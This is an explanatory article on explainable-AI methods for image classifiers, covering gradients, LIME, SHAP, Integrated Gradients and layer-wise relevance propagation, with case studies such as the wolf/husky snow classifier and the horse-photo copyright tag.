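# Explainable AI for image classifiers and other opaque models: methods, evidence and responsibility

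## Opaque image classifiers and what explanations are asked to do

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that looks for ways to show people why a learned model gave a particular output. A learned model's behaviour comes from numbers adjusted on examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Researchers developed many of the field's best-known methods on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of several classes such as "cat", "dog" or "ship". These programs can be very accurate, but the people who build them usually cannot say in ordinary terms how a given picture led to a given label. Such models are called black boxes because people can see their inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other.

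### From pixels to a class score

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In a greyscale image, each pixel has a single value, typically from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). In a colour image, each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes those numbers and returns a numerical score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score.

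Nobody knows how to write an image classifier by hand. In *Image Classification*, a University of Washington lecture, Krishna (2026) contrasts the task with sorting a list, for which a programmer can spell out the steps. Every pixel value changes when the camera moves, and changes in lighting, background or an animal's pose also alter the values. Comparing images pixel by pixel does not help much either. Krishna shows three altered copies of one photograph, one partly covered, one shifted by a pixel and one tinted, that are all the same numerical distance from the original. Programmers therefore collect labelled examples and use a training procedure to produce the classifier.

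The simplest image classifier is a linear classifier. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Each class has its own set of weights. Krishna gives an example with a four-pixel picture, in which the sum for the class "dog" is as follows.

| Pixel | Value | Weight for "dog" | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 1.5 | 84.0 |
| 2 | 231 | 1.3 | 300.3 |
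| 3 | 24 | 2.1 | 50.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The products add up to 434.7, and adding the bias of 3.2 gives "dog" a score of 437.9. "Cat" scores −96.8 and "ship" 60.75, so the classifier picks "dog". (The slide shows 61.95 for "ship", which leaves out the bias.)

The gradient of a score is the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the input's weight. Raising pixel 3 by one unit increases the "dog" score by 2.1, more than for any other pixel. But pixel 3 added only 50.4 to the score, while pixel 2 added 300.3. So even in a four-pixel picture, which pixel mattered most depends on whether we measure sensitivity or contribution, and either choice is defensible. Many explanation methods give each pixel a number of this kind, called an attribution, and display the numbers as a heat map over the picture.

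A neural network stacks many such weighted sums in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below, then applies a nonlinear function to them, in the simplest case replacing every negative number with zero. Without this nonlinear step, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single linear classifier. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images during the 2010s, the early layers apply the same small patch of weights at every position. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) examined a network with five convolutional layers, followed by layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer below, and 1,000 scores at the end. A last step called softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

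The weights come from training, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe in a review for *Nature*. The machine computes scores for a labelled picture, and a formula measures the error between those scores and the desired ones. The learning algorithm then works out how the error would change if each weight went up a little, and moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error. The review says a typical system might have hundreds of millions of weights. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on 1.2 million pictures, after which its top label was wrong for 39.7% of the validation pictures, a respectable error rate in 2013.

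Training holds the picture fixed and adjusts the weights. One can also hold the weights fixed and ask how the score responds to each pixel, which is what Simonyan and colleagues did. Near a given picture *I*₀, they approximate the score of class *c* by a linear function,

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b,

where *w* is the gradient of the score at *I*₀. The word "near" carries a lot of weight here. Suppose a unit computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, replaces a negative result with zero, and the score is three times what comes out. At *x*₁ = 10 and *x*₂ = 4, raising *x*₁ by one adds 3 to the score. Swap the two values and raising *x*₁ by one adds nothing, so the gradient is zero, although raising it by seven would add 3. A pixel with no gradient may still matter a good deal.

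### Why readable weights do not make a readable model

A trained network can be opaque even to someone who can print every weight and repeat every multiplication. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell pointed out that people use "opacity" for three different problems. The first is that a company or a state may keep a system secret to protect itself. The second is that most people cannot read code, so they could not understand even a published system. The third, which remains even for a specialist with full access, is a mismatch between optimisation over a very large number of dimensions and the way people reason. Burrell's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might split that task into finding a horizontal bar, a closed loop or a slanting stroke, but the trained network does not divide it up in any such way.

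A commercial face recognition product can easily have all three of these problems, and each needs a different remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy, and education narrows the gap in expertise. Explanation methods mostly address the mismatch, which neither disclosure nor education reduces.

Size makes a deep image classifier harder to understand, but the source of the difficulty is that its individual weights have no intuitive meaning on their own. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes two relevant tests: simulatability, which is whether a person could work through the model's whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposability, which is whether each part of the model has an intuitive meaning. A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and ten classes has 30,720 weights, too many for a person to simulate by hand. Each weight still belongs to one pixel value and one class,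 however, and the weights for a class, displayed as a picture, form a blurry template. A weight in the fourth layer of a deep network has no comparable meaning because its effect depends on the weights before and after it.

Lipton also questions whether some types of model are inherently easy to understand. A long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Linear weights can also mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

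### From printed rules to the DARPA programme

People wanted explanations from AI systems long before deep networks became a problem. In the 1970s researchers built expert systems, programs that reasoned with rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, a prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the hand-written rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. This took little extra work because the rules were already in a form people could read.

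Early AI systems' summaries of their own inner workings did not satisfy users for long. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give two reasons: a summary of a system's inner workings is not yet an explanation someone can use, and the systems failed too easily on real-world problems. The first reason still applies to many newer methods. During the 1990s some researchers tried to extract readable rules from trained neural networks, but the topic stayed fairly small until deep learning became widespread. In 2012 a deep network achieved a breakthrough on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and accurate models that nobody could interpret soon spread into applied work.

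DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals in 2016 and ran its explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. This definition covers more than explaining a single output. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, expressed the same aim as questions a user might ask, including why the system did not do something else, when it fails, and how to correct an error.

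Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some altered deep networks to learn more explainable features, and some built models with a more readable structure. Others used model induction, DARPA's term for experimenting on a finished model from outside and inferring a simpler approximation of its behaviour.

The programme began from the belief that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable. The graph used to illustrate this was a sketch with no measurements behind it. Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that one of the programme's techniques, which checks the image evidence behind a classification against the evidence seen in training, raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are small and come from one method, but they show that explanation need not reduce accuracy.

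The programme also tested explanations on about 12,700 people. Participants preferred systems that came with explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting the explanations could hinder them. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation works.

### Three distinctions

The word "explanation" covers things that need different tests. A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. An interpretable model is one whose own computation people can read as the reasons for its output. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes explaining how a model functions from explaining how it behaved. Lipton compares post hoc explanations to the accounts people give of their own decisions, which may be useful to listeners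 even though they reveal nothing about the mechanism of the speaker's brain. A post hoc account may not match the model's actual computation, which is the main argument for the interpretable models that researchers have built for bird species and mammograms.

Some explanations also concern a single prediction, while others concern the whole model. Simonyan and colleagues give an example of each. To explain one photograph, they compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel and draw its magnitude as a heat map. To show what the network has learned about a class in general, they start from a blank image and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the class score, with a penalty on large pixel values. They use the score rather than the softmax probability because the probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. A heat map for one photograph does not support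 claims about another, because the gradient may be quite different.

The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations causes the most trouble. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg consider a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. Its explanations will sound convincing because it learned from convincing ones, but nothing ensures that they reflect the computation they are meant to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

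A test of whether a heat map locates an object is easily mistaken for a test of whether it shows what the classifier relied on. Simonyan and colleagues entered their heat maps in a contest for locating objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, though their network had been trained without any object locations. So the maps do tend to fall on the object. But if a classifier recognised ships by the water around them, a faithful map would mark the water and do badly in that contest.

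Testing an explanation's faithfulness directly would require already knowing what the model's output depends on, so researchers use indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on models that produce text, notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, and it still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem.

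### Transparency, trustworthiness and responsibility

People often group several hopes for explanations together. Kara does so in an essay for the Technical University of Munich's institute for AI ethics, saying that people who understand a system will be more likely to trust it, and will be able to contest its decisions and hold its developers to account. These are separate claims, and different people have a stake in each.

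Explanations are first asked to provide transparency, meaning that information about a system reaches those who need it. Lipton uses the word more narrowly, to mean understanding the mechanism. Developers want transparency so that they can find faults, while *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) lists documented evidence and audit trails among regulators' needs. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that such formality may conflict with the simplicity that end users look for, so one document is unlikely to serve everyone. An explanation provides transparency if it is faithful and its reader can use it to predict the model's output on a new image or find a fault they would otherwise have missed. Turek describes a study in which radiologists received example cases as explanations of an algorithm that detects collapsed lungs. They could predict the algorithm's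 answer better than the condition itself, which meets the prediction criterion but does not amount to better diagnosis.

Trustworthiness matters most to expert users, such as doctors. Success should be measured by appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, rather than by increased trust. Explanations can undermine appropriate reliance. *Trust in AI* (2022) cites experiments in which people relied too heavily on transparent models, even ones that performed worse than a black box, and older work in which learning why an automated system had erred raised people's trust in it without good reason. It adds that users must also decide whether to trust the explanation itself.

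The same work argues that a black box is more trustworthy than a transparent model if it does the job better. One could conclude that accuracy is all a user needs, and this holds as long as the test resembles the job. Lipton retells a case where it did not. A model of pneumonia deaths assigned lower risk to patients with asthma, who had died less often in the records because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive. Measuring accuracy on similar records would not have exposed the problem, but an explanation of what the model's output depended on could have.

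People affected by a model's decisions, and the regulators who act for them, hope that explanations will help hold someone responsible. Early surveys did not always treat affected people as a separate group. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) counts an insurer's clients among the "users" of the tool that sets their premiums, together with the staff who operate it. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) separates the two groups. The distinction matters because staff want to know when to rely on the tool, while clients want grounds for an appeal. By Lipton's demanding standard, an explanation meant to support an appeal should make claims that can be shown to be false, and there should be a way to change the decision if they are. The provider that supplied the system or the deployer that used it must also be obliged to receive the appeal and answer it. Even a faithful heat map cannot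 settle which of them owes what. That is a question for theories of responsibility, and it becomes pressing when police act on an opaque face match.

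## The wolf and husky classifier: explaining a prediction by changing the image

Gradients capture only the effect of very small changes in the pixels. Another approach is to make a large change, such as covering part of the picture, then run the classifier again and see how far the score moves. This needs no access to the weights, so it works on any classifier that accepts a picture and returns a score. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and included an experiment on a deliberately flawed classifier.

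### A classifier trained to look for snow

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed the pictures through an early part of Inception, a network Google had already trained, and fitted a simple linear classifier to the numbers that came out. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled an animal "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

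The subjects were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels, eight of which were correct. The classifier had mislabelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which marked the regions that had counted most towards each label, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

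| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The shift is large, but Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. No comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking at the two mistakes a second time. A bigger problem is that every participant judged a bad model. Losing trust was the right response here, but a display that made people suspicious of every classifier would have produced the same drop. The fault was also easy to show, because snow fills large, visible areas of a photograph.

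Another experiment in the same work partly addresses the worry about indiscriminate suspicion. It compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One relied on message headers and the names of frequent posters, and the other was a cleaned-up version. The first scored higher on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on a fresh collection of web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). After reading explanations, online workers with no training in machine learning mostly picked the cleaned-up classifier, despite its lower held-out accuracy. A cruder method, which removed the most influential words one after another, also helped them, but less than LIME did.

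### How LIME builds an explanation

Researchers were covering parts of pictures to test classifiers before LIME. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position, a procedure now known as occlusion. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball" as long as the ball was still visible.

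Occlusion covers one place at a time, so it can miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two patches of snow is enough for the label "wolf", covering one of them changes nothing. LIME hides many regions at once, in random combinations:

1. Divide the picture into regions of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many altered copies, typically about 1,000, and in each copy hide a random selection of regions under a flat colour.
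3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the score for the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original, so that copies with few hidden regions count for more.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which regions are visible. Each region's coefficient is its attribution.

In symbols, let *f* be the classifier, *x* the picture, *z* an altered copy, and *z*′ a list with a 1 for each visible region and a 0 for each hidden one. The explanation is the simple model *g*, from a family *G* of simple models, that minimises

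L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over all the altered copies. The weight is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where *D* is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Ω penalizes complexity. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of regions with a non-zero coefficient, at ten in their demonstration. In that demonstration, Inception had classified an acoustic guitar as electric, and LIME marked the fretboard as the basis for that label, which makes the mistake look fairly reasonable.

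Ribeiro and colleagues name two built-in limits. First, no list of visible and hidden regions can explain why a model labels every sepia-toned picture "retro", because the tone is everywhere in the picture. Second, if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the original picture, no linear model will describe it well.

### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's weights come from a rule of thumb. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, start from a question in game theory: how should players divide a payoff that they earned together? For an image classifier, the players are the regions and the payoff is the score. Imagine uncovering the regions one by one, in some order, and crediting each region with the rise in the score at the moment it appears. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If *v*(*S*) is the score when only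 the regions in the set *S* are visible, and *F* is the set of all regions, then the value of region *i* is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a constant plus one number for each feature present. They then proved that within this class only Shapley values have three properties together:

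- Local accuracy: the constant and the attributions add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever else is present, its attribution does not fall.

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), defines *v*(*S*) as the model's expected output given only the features in *S*. Computing this exactly is infeasible for most pictures, because fifty regions have more than a quadrillion subsets and most classifiers cannot accept a picture with missing regions. They therefore fill the gaps with typical values, which amounts to assuming that the features are independent and, in the simplest version, that the model is linear.

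To avoid running through all the subsets, they use a regression. Kernel SHAP follows the same steps as LIME but drops the complexity penalty and gives a copy with |*S*| of *M* regions visible the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ],

where *C*(*M*, |*S*|) is the number of ways to choose |*S*| regions out of *M*. The weight is infinite for the complete picture and for the completely covered one, which forces the fitted model to match the classifier exactly at both ends. With these weights, a regression over all subsets returns the Shapley values, and a regression over a sample of subsets estimates them.

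Lundberg and Lee also checked SHAP values against people's intuitions. In one test, 30 people divided a sickness score between two symptoms. The score was 5 with either a fever or a cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley value of each is 1. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. This supports the Shapley rule as a way of sharing credit in a model people already understand, but it doesn't test what the rule reveals about a deep network.

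### One picture with two parts

Suppose a wolf classifier is given a photograph with only two regions, the animal's muzzle and the snow. Its score for "wolf" is 0.1 with both regions hidden, 0.2 with only the muzzle visible, 0.7 with only the snow visible, and 1.0 with both visible.

The muzzle and the snow can be uncovered in either order. Uncovering the muzzle raises the score from 0.1 to 0.2 if it comes first, and from 0.7 to 1.0 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.1 and 0.3, which is 0.2. The snow adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its value is 0.7. The two values add up to 0.9, which is the difference between the scores for the covered picture and the complete one.

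For LIME, let the weight halve with each hidden part: 1 for the complete picture, 0.5 for each picture with one part hidden, and 0.25 for the covered one. (The exponential formula gives these weights when σ² is about 1.44.) With no complexity penalty, LIME has to find the constant *b*, the muzzle coefficient *m* and the snow coefficient *s* that minimise

0.25(0.1 − b)² + 0.5(0.2 − b − m)² + 0.5(0.7 − b − s)² + (1.0 − b − m − s)².

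The solution is *b* ≈ 0.011, *m* ≈ 0.233 and *s* ≈ 0.733. Occlusion gives a third pair of numbers, since hiding only the muzzle lowers the classifier's output by 0.3 and hiding only the snow lowers it by 0.8.

| Method | Muzzle | Snow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| LIME with the weights above | 0.233 | 0.733 | 0.967 |
| Occlusion, one part at a time | 0.300 | 0.800 | 1.100 |

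In the covered picture, uncovering only the muzzle adds 0.1 and uncovering only the snow adds 0.6, but uncovering both adds 0.9 instead of 0.7. The methods differ in how they assign the extra 0.2, which comes from the combination. Shapley values split it evenly between the two parts, occlusion assigns all of it to each part and so counts it twice, and this LIME fit assigns two-thirds of it to each.

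The two-thirds comes from the weights. A linear model has no term for a combination, so it must be wrong for some of the pictures, and the weights determine which. LIME's weights keep the error small near the original picture, where the fitted model predicts 0.978 instead of 1.0, and allow a larger error at the covered picture, where it predicts 0.011 instead of 0.1. Kernel SHAP allows no error at the original or the covered picture, so its errors fall on the pictures in between. It predicts 0.3 for the muzzle alone and 0.8 for the snow alone, each 0.1 too high. If LIME's weights fell off faster, its answer would move towards the occlusion figures. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of weights also significantly changes how credit for non-linear effects is divided in larger models.

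These numbers are all correct, but they measure slightly different things. All of them rank the snow well above the muzzle, which is what the students needed to know.

### What counts as a part

A segmentation algorithm has to separate muzzle from snow in a real photograph, and how it draws the regions can determine whether the explanation reveals a shortcut. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort scanned pages into types such as invoices and budgets. Many of the pages carry printed identification codes that reveal their type, and earlier studies had found that models often rely on these codes.

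Telnoff and colleagues ran LIME on 60 pages with two kinds of regions. When the regions were boxes around pieces of text, the identification code was the most important region on 15 pages. When they were superpixels from SLIC, a standard algorithm designed for natural photographs, the code ranked in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. The code is so small that SLIC tends to merge it with the blank paper around it. LIME could reveal the role of snow in the husky photographs partly because the snow covers large areas.

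Segmentation may matter more than the choice between LIME and SHAP. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) recombined the steps of these methods into more than 300 procedures and tested them on 1,000 photographs and three networks. They scored each procedure by hiding pixels in order of supposed importance and measuring how the prediction changed. With thousands of random samples per picture, LIME's formula averaged 25.8%, SHAP's averaged 24.0%, and a plain average of the network's scores while a region was visible reached 25.6%. With only 50 samples, LIME and SHAP both fell to 6.8%, while the plain average fell to 16.0%. Segmentation also had a significant effect. Comparing LIME with SHAP at their default settings may therefore mostly measure the effect of those settings.

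### What replaces a hidden part

Hiding a region means painting something over it, and the classifier also responds to the paint. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in a photograph of a flatworm, and a convolutional network labelled the result "crossword puzzle". Across many photographs, blacked-out squares pushed the network's answers towards a few unrelated classes, such as mazes and cartons. This is a serious problem for LIME, which derives its explanations entirely from such pictures. Jain and colleagues repeated LIME with eight different fill colours and compared the regions it ranked most important. For the convolutional network, the explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random ones would.

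They offer two remedies. The first is to use a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes a picture as a set of patches. One can then leave a patch out instead of painting over it, so the fill colour no longer matters. The second is to train a convolutional network on pictures with missing patches, which makes it much less sensitive to them. Both remedies have drawbacks. Leaving out patches requires access to the inside of the model, which LIME was meant to work without, and a retrained network is a different model from the one somebody wanted explained.

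A third remedy is to fill the hole with something believable. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) show a photograph of a sticking plaster for which eight simple fills, including black and various average colours, all failed to mark the plaster as the most important region. When a generative model painted in a plausible background instead, the plaster ranked first. In another picture, however, the model used traces left at the edge of the hole to restore the rose hips it was supposed to remove. Enlarging the hole by a few pixels fixed this. On 100 photographs, their method did better than ordinary LIME on a measure of how well the marked area alone supports the label, but it took about 12 seconds per picture instead of 4.

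Sometimes the fill itself resembles what the network is trained to find. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that finds flooded areas in satellite radar images, where water usually looks dark. When they covered patches with the darkest available value, dry land appeared as strong evidence for the network's prediction. They suggest that a dark patch on land resembles water, so covering the land created a false flood. When they used the average value of land instead, the map reversed for some images, and land counted against the prediction.

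SHAP has a similar problem. A hidden feature can be replaced with values chosen without regard to the visible features, or only with values that would plausibly occur alongside them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites a description of this choice as "true to the model or true to the data", with neither option right for every purpose. Someone checking how a classifier will behave on ordinary photographs has more reason to want realistic replacements. A developer can also manipulate explanations of this kind to make a biased model look harmless.

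### Running the same explanation twice

Because LIME samples at random, two runs on the same picture and model can rank the regions differently. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but later measurements suggest that its robustness depends on how the picture is divided into regions. Telnoff and colleagues measured the rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.43 with superpixels from Quickshift, the default algorithm in LIME's software, 0.79 with SLIC, 0.93 with text boxes and 0.98 with a plain grid of 16 cells. Agreement fell when they made the grid finer, since with more regions LIME has to estimate more coefficients from the same number of samples.

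Lindl and colleagues report a much better figure for ordinary LIME on photographs, 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they compared only the ten most important regions, leaving out the many regions with coefficients near zero, whose order is mostly noise. Results for tabular data can be worse. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) excluded both LIME and SHAP from a scheme for combining explanations because their average robustness scores fell below its threshold for high instability.

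The simplest fix is to draw more samples, though this takes longer. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than forty modified versions of LIME. Some estimate how many samples a stable explanation needs, and others draw the altered copies from clusters of real data instead of at random. It is hard to tell which version works best, because about half were published without code and many papers compared their version only with the original LIME.

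Stability is also a limited goal, because a method that always paints the same misleading colour over the same badly drawn regions will return the same misleading answer every time. In the tests by Lindl and colleagues, realistic fills gave explanations that were better by the researchers' measure but slightly less stable, at 0.85 against 0.89.

### When methods disagree

People who explain models at work tend to run several methods and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They were bothered when methods produced different top features, ranked them in a different order or gave them different signs. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared, and by their standard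 the three methods in the muzzle and snow example agree.

Krishna and colleagues found that LIME and Kernel SHAP mostly agreed on photographs when both used the same regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the correlation was only 0.001 between SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, and Integrated Gradients, which adds them up along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

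*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that most reported disagreements are expected because the methods compute different quantities. It recommends checking that two methods explain the same score, use the same features, and treat missing features the same way. Only a disagreement that remains after those checks suggests a fault in a method. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly attributes disagreement to differences in how methods mask features and how they count interactions between features. The muzzle and snow example isolates the effect of counting interactions differently.

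This reply is correct, but it leaves users who want to know whether a classifier relies on snow to work out which quantity answers that question. The uniqueness proof for Shapley values does not settle which one to use, because it holds only for the properties that Lundberg and Lee chose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites another theorem, which shows that no attribution method can satisfy linearity, completeness (the attributions add up to the output) and a condition similar to faithfulness all at once.

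An explanation depends on the model as well as the method. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that good results for a method on one network do not carry over to another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses SHAP throughout and finds that attributions can differ even between models that make the same predictions. Two wolf classifiers could agree on every photograph in a test set while only one relied on the snow.

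## The horse photographs with a watermark: tracing a score back to pixels

LIME and SHAP test how a classifier's output changes when the picture is changed, without using the model's internals. Someone who has the weights can instead work backwards from the score through the layers, dividing the score until every pixel has a share. The best-known discovery credited to such a method is that one classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

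### A copyright tag in the corner

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures labelled with 20 kinds of object, which researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two designs on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that measures edge patterns in many small patches, summarises how the patches differ from typical ones, and gives the summary to a linear classifier. The other was a deep network trained first on ImageNet and then on the PASCAL classes.

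The Fisher vector classifier and the deep network performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60% respectively. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks pictures containing the object above the rest. (On sheep, the scores were 49.58% and 74.04%.) Anyone choosing between the two by test results would have thought them equally good at recognising horses.

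For one photograph, the deep network's heat map highlighted the horse, while nearly all the heat in the other classifier's map was in the bottom-left corner, where there was a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, in both the training and test sets, so relying on it improved a classifier's test score.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, made the case famous and checked it by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer found a horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. In an image of a sports car placed on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier found a horse only after they pasted in the tag. Across the test set, it recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures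 than in untagged ones, but the deep network showed no such difference.

The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to read the faces of his questioners and could not answer when he could not see them.

The tag was one of several shortcuts the Fisher vector classifier used. It recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two causes. The classifier divides every picture into fixed areas and describes each one separately, which makes it easy to learn a feature that always appears in the same corner. It was also trained only on the fairly small PASCAL collection, whereas the deep network had been trained on many kinds of animal in ImageNet.

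### When the gradient is zero

The simplest way back from a score to the pixels is the gradient, but it fails when a score saturates, meaning that it has reached a level where more of the same evidence makes no difference. Take a function of one input,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the score is 1 and the gradient is 0. A gradient map would leave this input blank, although the entire score depends on it: set *x* to zero and the score vanishes.

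Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, avoids this by adding up gradients along the straight line from a baseline *x*′, usually a black picture, to the actual picture *x*. Input *i* gets the attribution

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the path runs through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full difference between *f*(2) and *f*(0). In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with an average of the gradient over a number of steps along the path.

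The attribution depends on the baseline. If the baseline is *x*′ = 1 instead, the gradient is zero along the whole path and the attribution is 0, which is also correct because *f*(1) and *f*(2) are equal. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero because *x_i* − *x*′*_i* is zero, even if the classifier recognises the object by its blackness. LIME has the same difficulty with fill colours.

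### Dividing the score layer by layer

The horse maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which needs no baseline. It treats the score as an amount to share out. The output unit passes its score down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and those units do the same until the shares reach the pixels. If *x_i* is the output of unit *i* and *w_ij* the weight on its connection to unit *j* above, the contribution is *z_ij* = *x_i w_ij*, and the relevance of unit *i* is

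R_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) · R_j.

The fraction is unit *i*'s share of the input to unit *j*. The shares for each *j* add up to one, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel values add up to the score.

When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, their sum is close to zero, and dividing by it gives even small contributions very large shares. Bach and colleagues use two variants of the rule to prevent this. The ε rule adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator. The αβ rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, then subtracts β times the negative shares from α times the positive shares.

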